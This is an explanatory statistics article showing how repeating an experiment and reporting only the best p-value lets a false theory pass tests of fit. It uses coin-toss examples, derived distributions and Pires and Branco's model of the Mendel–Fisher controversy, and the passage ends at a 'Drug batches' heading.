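# How repeating experiments and reporting only the best p-value can make a false theory look confirmed

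## P-values and the two ways a theory can pass a test

A p-value is a number between 0 and 1 that researchers in medicine, psychology, genetics and many other fields use to judge how well data agree with a hypothesis. Readers usually assume that each one comes from a single planned test. That assumption is wrong when an experimenter repeats a study, or analyses it in more than one way, and reports only the p-value that suits the theory. A false theory can then look confirmed even if every number in the report is correct. Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, put a simple version of this habit into a formula. They wanted to explain why the pea counts of Gregor Mendel, the founder of genetics, fit his theory more closely than chance should allow, and they noticed that the same habit might make a wrong theory look right.

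### One hundred tosses of a coin

Suppose a theory holds that a certain coin lands heads half the time. Someone tosses it 100 times and gets 42 heads, 8 fewer than the theory predicts. Counts from 100 tosses of a fair coin scatter around 50 with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. Measured in that unit, the shortfall is z = (42 − 50)/5 = −1.6. The bell-shaped normal curve approximates such counts well, and about 11% of its area lies 1.6 or more units from the centre, counting both sides. So p is about 0.11. If the coin is fair, about 11% of all runs of 100 tosses will land at least as far from 50 as this one did. (Adding up the exact probabilities gives 0.13. The gap arises because the curve smooths over whole-number counts.)

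A p-value is the probability, if the hypothesis under test (the null hypothesis) is true, of getting data at least as far from its prediction as the data observed. The null hypothesis very often posits an effect of exactly zero, but Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that many writers use the term for any hypothesis under test. The coin theory is a null hypothesis in this wider sense.

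By convention, a p-value below 0.05 (the 5% level) counts against the null hypothesis. Forty-two heads do not reach this level, but 40 heads (z = −2, p about 0.046) would. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (Machete, 2026) recounts that Ronald Fisher, the British statistician who developed significance tests in the 1920s, used 0.05 in his own calculations but cautioned against prescribing any fixed threshold. Fisher worked with the null hypothesis alone. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson then added an explicit alternative hypothesis, which led to the idea of power, the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when that hypothesis is false.

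A test's power depends on how far the hypothesis is from the truth. If the coin lands heads 45% of the time, 100 tosses will give a p-value below 0.05 in about 17% of runs, so the test has about 17% power to detect that the coin is unfair.

### How p-values spread out over many runs

If we repeated the run of 100 tosses many times, each run would have its own p-value. The cumulative distribution function of a quantity gives, for each x, the probability that the quantity is at most x. We write F0 for the cumulative distribution function of the p-value from one unselected run.

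When the null hypothesis is true, F0(x) = x, which means that the p-value is uniform, or equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This follows from the definition of a result's p-value, which is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as far from the prediction. A p-value of 0.2 or less therefore means that the result is among the 20% of results expected under the null hypothesis that are furthest from the prediction. If the null hypothesis is true, such results occur 20% of the time. The same goes for any other percentage. An appendix to *The statistical significance filter leads to overconfident expectations of replicability* (2017) has the proof in one line of algebra.

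This argument holds for any number of tosses. More tosses measure the share of heads more precisely, but they also shrink the deviation that corresponds to a given p-value. A p-value of 0.11 corresponds to a shortfall of 8 percentage points with 100 tosses and 0.8 of a point with 10,000, and a fair coin strays that far equally often in both cases. Collecting more data therefore does not give a true theory higher p-values. Whatever the size of the study, a true theory gets a p-value below 0.05 in 5% of runs and above 0.95 in another 5%.

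Real tests only approximate this uniform distribution. Coin counts are whole numbers, so their p-values come in jumps, and a fair coin tossed 100 times gives p below 0.05 in 5.7% of runs instead of 5%. The jumps are larger with fewer trials. In Pires and Branco's figures for 35 trials of an event with probability 3/4, 24% of p-values are at or below 0.205. Tang, Craiu and Sun (2020), in *General Behaviour of P-Values Under the Null and Alternative*, show that the error from these jumps shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. But in their example with 750 observations from a very lopsided distribution, a test that should have rejected a true null hypothesis once in 10,000 runs did so about fifteen times as often. For the coin, and for most tests at the 5% level with reasonably large samples, we can still reason as if p-values were uniform.

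When the null hypothesis is false, the centre of z shifts away from 0. If a coin's true chance of heads is 0.45 and the null hypothesis is that it is fair, the number of heads in 100 tosses centres on 45 and z centres on −1. Results that would be rare for a fair coin become more common, and so do small p-values. The shift is proportional to the discrepancy (the distance between what the theory predicts and what is true) and to the square root of the number of tosses, so quadrupling the tosses has the same effect as doubling the discrepancy. The figures below use the normal approximation that Pires and Branco give for this kind of test. In every row the null hypothesis is that the coin is fair.

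| Tosses | True chance of heads | Centre of z | Runs with p below 0.05 | Runs with p above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0 | 5% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.45 | −1.0 | 17% | 33% |
| 400 | 0.45 | −2.0 | 52% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | −3.2 | 89% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.40 | −2.0 | 52% | 8% |

The fourth column is F0(0.05), which for the false theories is also the power of the test at the 5% level. Zuev (2016), in *Statistical Inference*, explains the p-value as the level at which a test would first reject if the level were raised gradually from zero. So the p-value is at most x exactly when the test rejects at level x, and for a false null hypothesis F0(x) is the test's power at level x. The last column matters more for what follows. With 100 tosses and a true chance of 0.45, a third of all runs give the false theory a p-value above 0.5, so an experimenter who wants a comfortable-looking p-value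 for it will not need many runs to get one. With 1,000 tosses, it would take many more runs.

### The theory as null hypothesis, and the theory as its rival

So far the theory has itself been the null hypothesis, and it passes if the p-value is not small. This is a test of fit. Much of science instead uses tests for an effect, in which the theory passes if the p-value is small. For example, a researcher who believes that a drug lowers blood pressure takes "the drug does nothing" as the null hypothesis and hopes to reject it. The p-value is calculated the same way in both kinds of test, but most of the conclusions a reader would draw from it are reversed.

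| | Test of fit | Test for an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Example of a theory | The coin lands heads half the time | The drug lowers blood pressure |
| Null hypothesis | The theory itself | The drug has no effect |
| The theory passes when | p is above 0.05 | p is below 0.05 |
| True theory | p is uniform; it passes 95% of the time | p crowds towards 0; it passes as often as the power allows |
| False theory | p crowds towards 0; it passes whenever the test lacks the power to catch it | p is uniform if there is no effect at all; it passes 5% of the time |
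| Most favourable p-value | The largest | The smallest |

The psychologist Paul Meehl described the consequences of this reversal in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (Meehl, 1967). A theory in physics usually predicts a number, so the theory itself serves as the null hypothesis. A theory in psychology usually predicts only that one group will score higher than another. Better instruments and more data therefore make the test harder for the physicist's theory to pass and easier for the psychologist's. Gelman (2026), in *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and*, uses planetary orbits as an example from physics. Enough data will reject Copernicus's circles, then Kepler's ellipses, and each rejection of a favoured model is a chance to learn something. A psychologist who rejects "no difference" has mostly learned that the sample was big enough. Meehl (1990) listed genetics,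 along with chemistry and astronomy, among the sciences where, as in physics, a significant result endangers the theory. Mendel's ratios, such as three round peas to one wrinkled, are numerical predictions of this kind.

Meehl's claim that the psychologist's test gets easier depends on the extra premise that groups of people are practically never exactly equal on anything. Some evidence for this came from data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors, in which 91% of the pairings among 45 miscellaneous variables, from birth order to interest in woodworking, showed a statistically significant association. If some difference always exists, a worthless theory will predict its direction correctly half the time, and a study with perfect power will make every correct prediction a significant result. The worthless theory's success rate therefore rises towards one half as the study improves.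 In a test of fit, by contrast, a wrong theory's success rate falls towards zero. If the true probability is 0.45, the coin theory passes 83% of the time with 100 tosses and 11% with 1,000. Meehl granted that his premise was less convincing for true experiments, where the researcher assigns people to groups at random, though he thought it held there too. Where an effect really is zero, the 5% in the table applies at any sample size.

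Most of the literature on p-hacking concerns the right-hand column. P-hacking is the use of repeated studies or open choices to reach a wanted p-value, while leaving the other attempts unreported. The American Statistical Association's guidance, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), is typical. It condemns running many analyses and reporting only those with certain p-values, "typically those passing a significance threshold", because this produces a spurious excess of significant results. In a test of fit, researchers are tempted to seek large p-values, so the same conduct would leave too few significant results. The TIBCO software manual uses the term "Accept-Support" testing for tests in which the researcher hopes to keep the null hypothesis, and notes that this occurs frequently when researchers fit models to data.

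### What a pass is worth

Even an honest pass in a test of fit is weak support for a theory. With 42 heads, the fair-coin theory passes with a p-value of 0.11, but a rival theory that the coin lands heads only 35% of the time gets a slightly higher p-value, 0.14, from the same tosses. Every theory that puts the chance of heads between about 0.33 and 0.52 passes at the 5% level. Greenland and colleagues point out that any p-value below 1 means some other hypothesis fits the data better than the one being tested, and that a large p-value often shows only that the data cannot distinguish among many hypotheses.

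Passing this test is weak evidence that the coin is fair. A fair coin passes 95% of the time and a coin with a 0.45 chance of heads passes 83% of the time, so a pass should shift the odds between the two by a factor of only 95/83, or about 1.14. With 1,000 tosses the factor is above 8, which makes a pass much stronger evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the theory was to fail if it were false, and we can't work that out from the p-value alone.

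Readers make this mistake often. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret statistical results, and found misunderstandings in every group. In research on Australian university students, 39% took a non-significant result to mean "no effect", but only 13% did when they saw a confidence interval, the range of values that the data do not reject (for the coin, 0.33 to 0.52). This misreading leads people to give up on a theory too soon if the test was for an effect the theory predicts, or to believe the theory if the test was of how well it fits the data.

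Selection weakens the support further. Suppose the true chance of heads is 0.45, and an experimenter who believes it is 0.5 gets 39 heads in 100 tosses (p about 0.03). The experimenter decides that the tossing was careless, tosses another 100 times, gets 47 heads (p about 0.55) and publishes only the second run. The published p-value is calculated correctly, but the reader doesn't know how the experimenter chose it. The 83% pass rate above was for a single run that would have been published whatever its result. Greenland and colleagues treat the absence of such selection as one of the assumptions behind any p-value, and they note that a p-value may be large simply because someone picked it for being large. The reader can't tell this from the p-value alone, and would have to know how many times the experimenter tossed the coin and what first result the experimenter would have accepted without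 a second run.

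## Repeating once and reporting the better result

In Pires and Branco's model A, an experimenter runs the study and computes the p-value. If the p-value is at least a, the repetition threshold, the experimenter reports it. Otherwise, the experimenter runs the study once more and reports the larger of the two p-values.

With a = 0 the experimenter never repeats, and with a = 1 the experimenter always does. Most of the examples below use a = 0.2. For 100 tosses of a supposedly fair coin, that means repeating any run with 43 heads or fewer, or 57 or more, because 43 heads give a p-value of 0.16 and 44 heads give 0.23. An experimenter can follow this rule without computing a p-value, and perhaps without thinking of it as a rule, by redoing any run whose count is more than six away from 50. Pires and Branco say that they don't imagine Mendel computing p-values. The model also covers someone who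 did two runs for other reasons and chose between them when writing up, provided that they keep the first run unless it looks poor.

### Deriving the distribution of reported p-values

Let X1 be the first p-value, X2 the second and X the reported one. Both runs are the same experiment, so each p-value is at most x with probability F0(x). The runs are independent, so we can multiply their probabilities. We want the probability that X is at most x, which depends on whether x is below or above a.

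The first case is when x is below a. A reported p-value of at most x then means that the experimenter repeated the study, because a first p-value of a or more would have been reported without a repeat. The experimenter reports the larger of the two p-values, so both must be at most x. The probability of that is F0(x) × F0(x).

If x is above a, a reported p-value of at most x can come about in two ways:

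- The first p-value lies between a and x, and the experimenter reports it. This has probability F0(x) − F0(a).
- The first p-value is below a, and the second is at most x. The first is already below x, so only the second can push the reported value above x. This has probability F0(a) × F0(x).

Adding the two gives [1 + F0(a)]F0(x) − F0(a). So the cumulative distribution function of the reported p-value is

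- F0(x)², for x up to a;
- [1 + F0(a)]F0(x) − F0(a), for x above a.

The two formulas agree at x = a, where both equal F0(a)², and the second reaches 1 at x = 1, as it must.

The second formula is easier to understand in the form F0(x) − F0(a)[1 − F0(x)]. The first term is the share of single runs with a p-value of at most x. The second term subtracts the share where the first p-value fell below a and the second came out above x. How often a repeat raises the reported p-value above x in this way depends on F0(a), the probability of a disappointing first run. This probability is larger for a false theory than for a true one, so experiments testing a false theory are repeated more often.

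### When the theory is true

If the theory is true, F0(x) = x, and the formulas become x² for x ≤ a and (1 + a)x − a for x > a. Pires and Branco derive this case first because they take Mendel's theory to be correct.

If 1,000 experimenters each test a true theory with a = 0.2, about 200 of them get a first p-value below 0.2 and repeat the study. About 160 of those get a second p-value above 0.2 and report it. The other 40 get two p-values below 0.2 and must report one of them. So 4% of the reported p-values are below 0.2, compared with 20% if everyone had run the study once. The reduction is proportionally larger at the 5% level. About 50 experimenters get a first p-value below 0.05, and only two or three of them get a second one below 0.05. The share of reported p-values below 0.05 therefore drops from 5% to 0.25%.

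The density, the slope of the cumulative distribution function, measures how concentrated the p-values are around each x. For single runs of a true theory, it is 1 everywhere. For the reported p-values, it is 2x below a and 1 + a above. With a = 0.2, it rises from 0 to 0.4 below the threshold, then jumps to 1.2 and stays there. P-values above the threshold are therefore still evenly spread, but 20% more common than in single runs. The mean reported p-value is 1/2 + a/2 − a²/2 + a³/6, which is 0.58 at a = 0.2, compared with 0.50 for single runs. If the experimenter always runs the study twice, the mean is 2/3.

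The figure of 0.25% doesn't depend on the choice of a = 0.2, because the first formula applies at x = 0.05 for any threshold of 0.05 or more, and it doesn't contain a. An experimenter who repeats only outright failures will therefore report a failure exactly as rarely as one who runs every study twice, but needs only about 50 extra runs per 1,000 studies of a true theory instead of 1,000.

Repeating the bad results, rather than results chosen at random, matters a great deal. For comparison, Pires and Branco consider a model B, in which the experimenter repeats at random with a fixed probability b and still reports the larger p-value. The reported distribution for a true theory is then (1 − b)x + bx². With b = 0.2, the experimenter does as many extra runs as in model A with a = 0.2, but 4.05% of the reported p-values are still below 0.05, because most of the extra runs repeat studies that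 had already come out well. Pires and Branco included model B as an exercise and didn't think anyone would behave that way.

Nonetheless, *Two P or Not Two P* (2024), a review of methods for combining p-values, recommends the same mixture, which it calls the Mendel distribution, for collections in which some p-values are the better of two. The review describes a researcher who repeats an experiment because the first p-value was unsatisfactory. Such a researcher would repeat bad results, but a mixture with fixed weights assumes that repeats are equally likely after good and bad first results. Model A fits this motive better, with its direction reversed where the researcher wants a small p-value.

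### When the theory is false

In an appendix, Pires and Branco apply the same rule to a theory that is wrong. The derivation above still holds, since it never assumed that F0(x) = x. What changes is F0 itself, and for that they need a specific test. Suppose the theory says that the probability of a success (heads, or a round pea) is p0, while it is really p1. For a reasonably large number of trials n, the normal approximation gives

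F0(x) = Φ((−c − δ)/η) + 1 − Φ((c − δ)/η).

Φ(t) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of t. A result c standard deviations from the theory's prediction, in either direction, has a p-value of x. The cutoff c is 1.96 for x = 0.05 and 1.28 for x = 0.2. Pires and Branco write z for c. The first term is the probability of a result more than c standard deviations below the prediction, and the rest is the probability of a result more than c standard deviations above it.

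The other two quantities describe where the results really fall when we measure them in the theory's own units:

- δ = √n × (p1 − p0)/√(p0(1 − p0)) is their centre. It grows in proportion to the discrepancy and to the square root of n.
- η = √(p1(1 − p1)/(p0(1 − p0))) is their standard deviation. It stays close to 1 unless the theory is badly wrong.

If the theory is right, δ is 0, η is 1 and the formula reduces to F0(x) = x.

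For a coin that lands heads 45% of the time, a predicted rate of 50%, and 100 tosses, δ = 10 × (−0.05)/0.5 = −1 and η = √(0.2475/0.25) = 0.995. At x = 0.05, the first term is Φ((−1.96 + 1)/0.995) = Φ(−0.965) = 0.167. Runs with far too many heads add 0.0015, so F0(0.05) is 0.169, the 17% given earlier for single runs. With one repeat, the chance that both runs give a p-value of 0.05 or less is 0.169², or 2.8%.

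The same steps give F0(0.2) = 0.400 and F0(0.5) = 0.674. With a = 0.2, the distribution of reported p-values is 0.400² = 0.16 at x = 0.2 and 1.400 × 0.674 − 0.400 = 0.54 at x = 0.5. The table compares these values with those for a fair coin. Each entry is the share of p-values at most x.

| x | Fair coin, single run | Fair coin, reported | 0.45 coin, single run | 0.45 coin, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
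| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The last column stays close to the second, so the selected p-values for the wrong theory are distributed almost like unselected p-values for a right one. The two distributions differ by at most about 0.046, near x = 0.56, whereas the distribution of p-values from single runs of the 0.45 coin differs from uniform by up to 0.21.

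This happens because two distortions nearly cancel. A wrong theory produces too many small p-values, and the experimenter's rule removes small p-values. Around x = 0.05, for example, single runs of the 0.45 coin produce p-values about 2.2 times as densely as a fair coin would. The rule multiplies that density by 2F0(0.05), or 0.34, which reduces it to 0.74 times the fair coin's. Above the threshold, single runs produce too few p-values, and the rule multiplies their density by 1.4. The two distortions need not be the same size, but they happen to match fairly well when δ is about 1 in either direction.

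The extra tosses could have helped show that the theory was false. If the experimenter had always tossed the coin 200 times and counted every toss, the p-value would have fallen below 0.05 in about 29% of cases, up from 17% with 100 tosses. Doing two runs and reporting only the better one lowers the share to 2.8%.

### Larger samples and larger errors

Pires and Branco plot three combinations of n and p1 and conclude that it is easy to make the theory look correct in the case just described, but harder as n grows or as p1 moves away from p0. The next table shows how quickly the difficulty increases when the theory's predicted value is 0.5 and a is 0.2.

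| Tosses | True chance of heads | δ | Single runs with p below 0.05 | Reported p below 0.05 | Reported p at most 0.2 | Reported p at most 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0 | 5% | 0.25% | 4% | 40% |
| 100 | 0.45 | −1.0 | 17% | 2.8% | 16% | 54% |
| 400 | 0.45 | −2.0 | 52% | 27% | 59% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | −3.2 | 89% | 79% | 94% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.40 | −2.0 | 52% | 27% | 59% | 85% |

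With 1,000 tosses, the experimenter has to repeat 97% of the time, and the second run usually turns out as badly as the first. Reporting the better result still raises the chance of a good one, but good results are very rare.

The last row nearly repeats the third, because doubling the discrepancy and quadrupling the tosses each double δ. η is 0.980 in one row and 0.995 in the other, so the shares below 0.05 differ, but only in the fourth decimal place. The same is true of tests of a mean. In *The Behavior of the P-Value When the Alternative Hypothesis Is True*, Hung, O'Neill and colleagues (1997) found that sample size and effect size influence the distribution of the p-value only through √n times the effect size.

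The effect of one repeat on a false theory's chance of passing depends only on P = F0(0.05), the power of the test at the 5% level. A false theory fails a single run with probability P and fails both runs with probability P². Repeating once and reporting the better result therefore raises its chance of passing from 1 − P to 1 − P², an increase by a factor of 1 + P.

One repeat therefore always less than doubles a false theory's chance of passing. It also adds at most 25 percentage points, since the gain is P(1 − P), which is largest when P is one half. The coin with a 0.45 chance of heads is close to that worst case when tossed 400 times, and the false theory's pass rate rises from 48% to 73%. With 100 tosses, the false theory already passes 83% of the time, so a repeat adds less. With 1,000 tosses, its chance nearly doubles, but only from 11% to 21%.

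Researchers who plan a study carefully often aim for a power of 90%. If a test of fit has 90% power against a particular false theory, one repeat raises the theory's chance of passing from 10% to 19%. In the tests that Hung and colleagues analyse, a study with 90% power has only a 5% chance of producing a p-value above 0.10, and half of such studies produce one of about 0.001 or less. An experimenter who wants a p-value above 0.10 and allows one repeat still has slightly less than a 10% chance of getting one. High power therefore protects fairly well against this kind of selection, at least when the experimenter stops at one repeat.

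At low power, readers have almost no protection against a false theory. A reader who knows that true theories fail 5% of honestly reported tests might become suspicious if a theory failed more often than that. But when the experiment is repeated once and only the better result is reported, a false theory fails only if both experiments reject it, which has probability P². This exceeds 5% only if the power, P, is above 22%, which takes about 145 tosses for the 0.45 coin. With fewer tosses, the false theory will fail less often in the published record than a true theory would with honest reporting.

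### A single pass and a whole set of p-values

"Looks correct" can mean that one reported result passes its test, or that a collection of reported p-values has the uniform distribution we would expect from a true theory. Pires and Branco use the second meaning when they say that selection makes an incorrect theory look correct if the reported distribution is close to uniform. The same experimenter's results can meet one of these standards and fail the other.

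When only the better of two results is reported, a theory needs to pass just one of the two tests, which makes passing easier. With one repeat, the wrong theory passes 97% of the time with 100 tosses and 73% of the time with 400. A reader can't tell from the reported p-value alone that it was the better of two. Santos, Brilhante and Mendonça (2024) write in *Tables with Critical Values for the Meta-Analysis of Genuine and Fake p-Values* that there is still no reliable procedure for estimating which p-values in a collection were selected this way, or how many were.

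It is harder to make a false theory look confirmed across several reports. Suppose ten experimenters all believe that the coin is fair, follow the rule, and publish one result each. If each tosses a 0.45 coin 400 times per run, the chance that all ten results pass is only about 5%. A reader who sees two or three failures in ten has good reason to doubt the theory, even though any one of the reports would probably have looked fine alone. With 100 tosses per run, the chance that all ten pass is 75%, which is higher than the 60% chance that ten honest single tests of a fair coin would all pass.

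Checking the whole distribution of p-values is even more demanding, because it uses more than the number of failures. Pires and Branco do this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between the observed cumulative distribution of a set of p-values and the expected one. They apply it to 84 p-values from Mendel's experiments. They calculate that, with that many values, a gap of 0.19 has a p-value of 0.004 and a gap of 0.06 has a p-value of 0.88. The test rejects the expected distribution at the 5% level when the gap exceeds about 0.15.

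Consider what this test would make of 84 studies with 100 tosses each:

- If the coin is a 0.45 coin and the experimenters report single runs, the underlying gap is 0.21, and the test will usually detect that something is wrong.
- If they repeat with a = 0.2, the gap shrinks to 0.046, and the test will seldom notice anything. It would take nearly 900 p-values before the rejection limit came down to a gap that small.
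- If the coin is fair and the experimenters repeat with a = 0.2, the gap is 0.16, because only 4% of the p-values are below 0.2. The test will usually reject uniformity.

So a reader who checks whether the p-values are uniform may accept the false theory and distrust the true one. When only the better result is reported, the true theory fits too well, as Fisher noticed in Mendel's data, while the false theory fits about as well as a true theory should without selection. A very good fit is a reason to suspect selection, but an ordinary fit does not rule it out.

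The threshold made no difference to the number of failures, but it does affect how close the reported p-values come to a uniform distribution. Suppose the experimenters with the 0.45 coin repeat only outright failures, so that a = 0.05. They still report a failure just 2.8% of the time. But they keep all the first results between 0.05 and 0.2, and a wrong theory produces too many of those. The distribution is then much further from uniform, with a largest gap of about 0.13. For any threshold between 0.2 and 1, the gap stays below 0.05. The experimenters therefore don't need to choose the threshold carefully, because a habit of redoing results that look somewhat off is enough to make the distribution nearly uniform.

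With 400 tosses, no choice of threshold achieves this. At a = 0.2 the gap is about 0.41, and even an experimenter who always runs the study twice would report p-values below 0.2 59% of the time. At this sample size, one repeat can still let a wrong theory pass most individual tests, but it cannot make a sizeable collection of p-values look right.

### Independence, the fixed threshold and the single repeat

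The derivation multiplies the probabilities for the first and second runs, which is valid only if the runs are independent. The second run will tend to resemble the first if it reuses some of the same data or if a temporary fault in the apparatus affects both. The share of reported failures will then lie between P² and P, which for the 0.45 coin with 100 tosses means between 2.8% and 17%. If the second run always reproduces the first, the share is P and repeating achieves nothing. The figures above assume independent runs, so they are for the case where repeating helps the experimenter most.

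Judging a whole set of p-values also requires the studies to be independent, and there can be ordinary reasons why they are not. For instance, *Mendel's pea crosses* (Ellis, Hofer and colleagues, 2019) suggests that Mendel may have scored two traits on the same plants in experiments that later statisticians treated as separate.

A fixed threshold is also an idealisation, because people who decide by eye will be stricter on some days than on others. If the threshold varies from study to study for reasons unrelated to the results, the reported distribution is an average of the distributions for the different values of a. The share of failures is still P² as long as the threshold never drops below 0.05.

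A threshold that depends on circumstances is harder to analyze. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) models a researcher who wants a significant estimate and can keep drawing new ones at a cost. The researcher draws again only if the expected improvement is worth more than the cost of the next draw. The cutoff below which another attempt is worthwhile therefore depends on the costs and can change with each draw. In model A, repeats have no cost and the threshold a is given.

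Whether the experimenter compares the two p-values matters less. The coin experimenter who blamed careless tossing threw away the first run and published the second. This is not quite model A, because the second run might have been worse. The two rules give the same distribution for x above a, because once the first p-value is below a, only the second can bring the reported value above it, but they differ below a. With a = 0.2, an experimenter who always publishes the second run after repeating would report a failure for the 0.45 coin in 0.400 × 0.169 = 6.7% of cases, compared with 2.8% for one who picks the larger p-value. For a fair coin the figures are 1% and 0.25%. So an experimenter who sincerely believes that the first run was faulty, and never looks at it again, still gets most of the benefit.

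The normal approximation introduces a smaller error. With exact binomial probabilities, 100 tosses of the 0.45 coin give a p-value below 0.05 in about 18% of single runs and 3.4% of reported results, instead of 17% and 2.8%. For samples too small for the approximation, *Distribution of a p-Value When the Alternative Hypothesis is True* (2025) uses exact calculations for outcomes with two possible values. When studies of different sizes are combined, their p-values jump at different points, so the combined distribution is much smoother. Pires and Branco calculated the exact distribution for all 84 of Mendel's experiments combined and found it very close to uniform. The cumulative distribution of the larger of two p-values was also close to x², though both results departed somewhat from these patterns near 1.

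The assumption that most limits the damage is that researchers repeat an experiment only once. *Two P or Not Two P* treats this as the only realistic case because repeating an experiment takes time and money, and a researcher who has had two bad results has reason to give up. That is plausible for an experiment that takes a season in a pea garden, but much less so for one that takes ten minutes at a keyboard. With 1,000 tosses per run, 79% of the experimenters who believe in the wrong theory will fail twice, and those who have the time and money for a third run may well try it.

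## Repeating until the test passes

An experimenter willing to do more than two runs has two obvious options. One is to do a fixed number of runs, k, and report the largest p-value. The other is to keep going until a run passes at the 5% level, then report that run.

The largest of k independent p-values is at most x only if all k of them are, so its cumulative distribution function is F0(x)^k. A false theory fails only if every run rejects it, which has probability P^k, where P = F0(0.05) is again the power of the test. For the coin that lands heads 45% of the time, tossed 1,000 times per run, P is 0.887. If the experimenter reports only the largest p-value, the theory that the coin is fair fails 79% of the time with two runs, 55% with five, 30% with ten and 5% with twenty-five.

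An experimenter who repeats an experiment until it passes the test always gets a pass eventually, so the important quantity is the number of runs it takes. If each run fails with probability P, the chance that the first pass comes on run number j is P^(j−1) × (1 − P), which is a geometric distribution. Its mean, m, satisfies m = 1 + P × m, because the experimenter always does one run and with probability P is then back at the start. This gives m = 1/(1 − P). A true theory passes each run with probability 0.95, so it needs an average of 1/0.95, or about 1.05, runs, whatever the sample size.

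### The price of a pass

The number of repeats a false theory needs to pass the test depends heavily on the size of each run. The table again uses the 0.45 coin, with the theory that it is fair.

| Tosses per run | Runs that fail | Expected runs to a pass | Expected tosses to a pass | Runs needed for a 95% chance of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17% | 1.2 | 120 | 2 |
| 400 | 52% | 2.1 | 830 | 5 |
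| 1,000 | 89% | 8.8 | 8,800 | 25 |
| 2,500 | 99.9% | 890 | 2.2 million | about 2,660 |

Making each run 25 times as long multiplies the average number of tosses needed to get a pass by more than 18,000. With 100 tosses, the 0.45 coin gives 45 heads on average and the fair-coin theory passes with 41 or more, so a typical run passes. With 1,000 tosses, the average is 450 and a pass takes at least 470, a bit more than one standard deviation above the average. With 2,500 tosses, the average is 1,125 and a pass takes 1,202, about three standard deviations above. The required number of standard deviations grows with the square root of the sample size, and the probability of a normal variable deviating that far falls faster than exponentially with the distance.

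Running many small studies therefore protects a false theory with fewer tosses than running a few large ones. Suppose the experimenter has 1,000 tosses in total. If they all go into one run, the theory passes 11% of the time. Splitting them into two runs of 500 and reporting the better one raises this to 63%, and four runs of 250 raise it to 98%. With ten runs of 100, the chance that all ten fail is less than one in ten million. The coin and the total number of tosses are the same in each case, so the evidence against the theory is too. The theory passes more often because the shorter runs are too small to reject it reliably and the experimenter discards all but the best one.

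Pires and Branco end their appendix by remarking that extra repetitions make it "easy to make any theory look correct". Repetition can do this whenever a run has any chance of passing, because P^k, the chance that all k runs fail, shrinks towards zero as k grows. But it is not always easy. With 10,000 tosses per run, the experimenter with the 0.45 coin would need more than a quadrillion runs on average, which is not feasible.

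But the remark is much closer to true if the experimenter also chooses the size of the runs. For example, the theory that a coin is fair is badly wrong if the coin lands heads only a quarter of the time. By exact binomial probabilities, getting a pass takes an average of about 3,000 runs of 100 tosses (300,000 tosses), but only 2.6 runs of 20 tosses (52 tosses). So "any theory" is close to true if readers accept tiny studies, but false if they insist on large ones.

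The remark can also mean that a whole set of reported p-values looks uniform. With 400 tosses per run, one repeat is not enough to achieve this for the 0.45 coin, but seven runs are. If the experimenter always reports the best of seven p-values, 15% of the reported values are below 0.2, 53% are below 0.5 and 91% are below 0.9. The largest gap from a uniform distribution is about 0.06, and each reported p-value requires 2,800 tosses. With 1,000 tosses per run, the largest gap is about 0.12 even at the best number of runs per reported p-value, which is around 80.

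The number of runs that makes the results look ordinary depends on the number of tosses and on how wrong the theory is. It is two with 100 tosses and seven with 400. An experimenter who believes the theory doesn't know how wrong it is, and would choose the right number of runs only by accident.

### What each rule leaves behind

Too many runs push the reported p-values towards 1. For a true theory, the best of k p-values has the cumulative distribution x^k and a mean of k/(k + 1). With ten runs, 65% of reported p-values are above 0.9, compared with 10% for single runs. The false theory about the 0.45 coin also fits suspiciously well when each run has few tosses. With ten runs of 100 tosses, 47% of its reported p-values are above 0.9. With ten runs of 1,000 tosses, fewer than 1% are, because ten attempts are barely enough to get a pass.

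Stopping at the first pass produces no such pile-up. The reported run is an ordinary passing run, so its p-value follows the single-run distribution F0 with everything below 0.05 cut off. For x above 0.05, the cumulative distribution function is [F0(x) − F0(0.05)]/[1 − F0(0.05)], whether the test passes on the first attempt or the fortieth.

The most obvious sign of this practice is that no reported p-value is ever below 0.05. It takes many results to notice, because a true theory fails only 5% of honest tests. If the theory were true and every result were reported, the chance of seeing no failures would drop below 5% only after 59 results.

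Reported p-values can also reveal a false theory, because a theory that usually fails the test tends to land just above the cutoff when it passes. With a true theory, 16% of the p-values reported under this rule lie between 0.05 and 0.20. For the 0.45 coin, the share is 28% with 100 tosses per run, 52% with 400, 74% with 1,000 and 92% with 2,500. Larger samples therefore increase the number of runs needed to get a false pass and make a collection of false passes easier to recognize, but both effects are weak with 100 tosses.

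Pooling all the runs removes the effect of selecting the best one. Two pooled runs of 100 tosses are equivalent to one run of 200, so the test rejects the false theory about 29% of the time. With ten pooled runs, equivalent to one run of 1,000, it rejects the theory 89% of the time.

The experimenter has to pool in every study, though, including those that began well. If the experimenter does a second run only when the first fails, and then pools the two, the false theory fails in about 12% of cases. That is much better than the 2.8% from reporting the better of two runs, but still below the 17% from a single run reported whatever the result, because first runs that pass by luck are never repeated.

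### Drug batches

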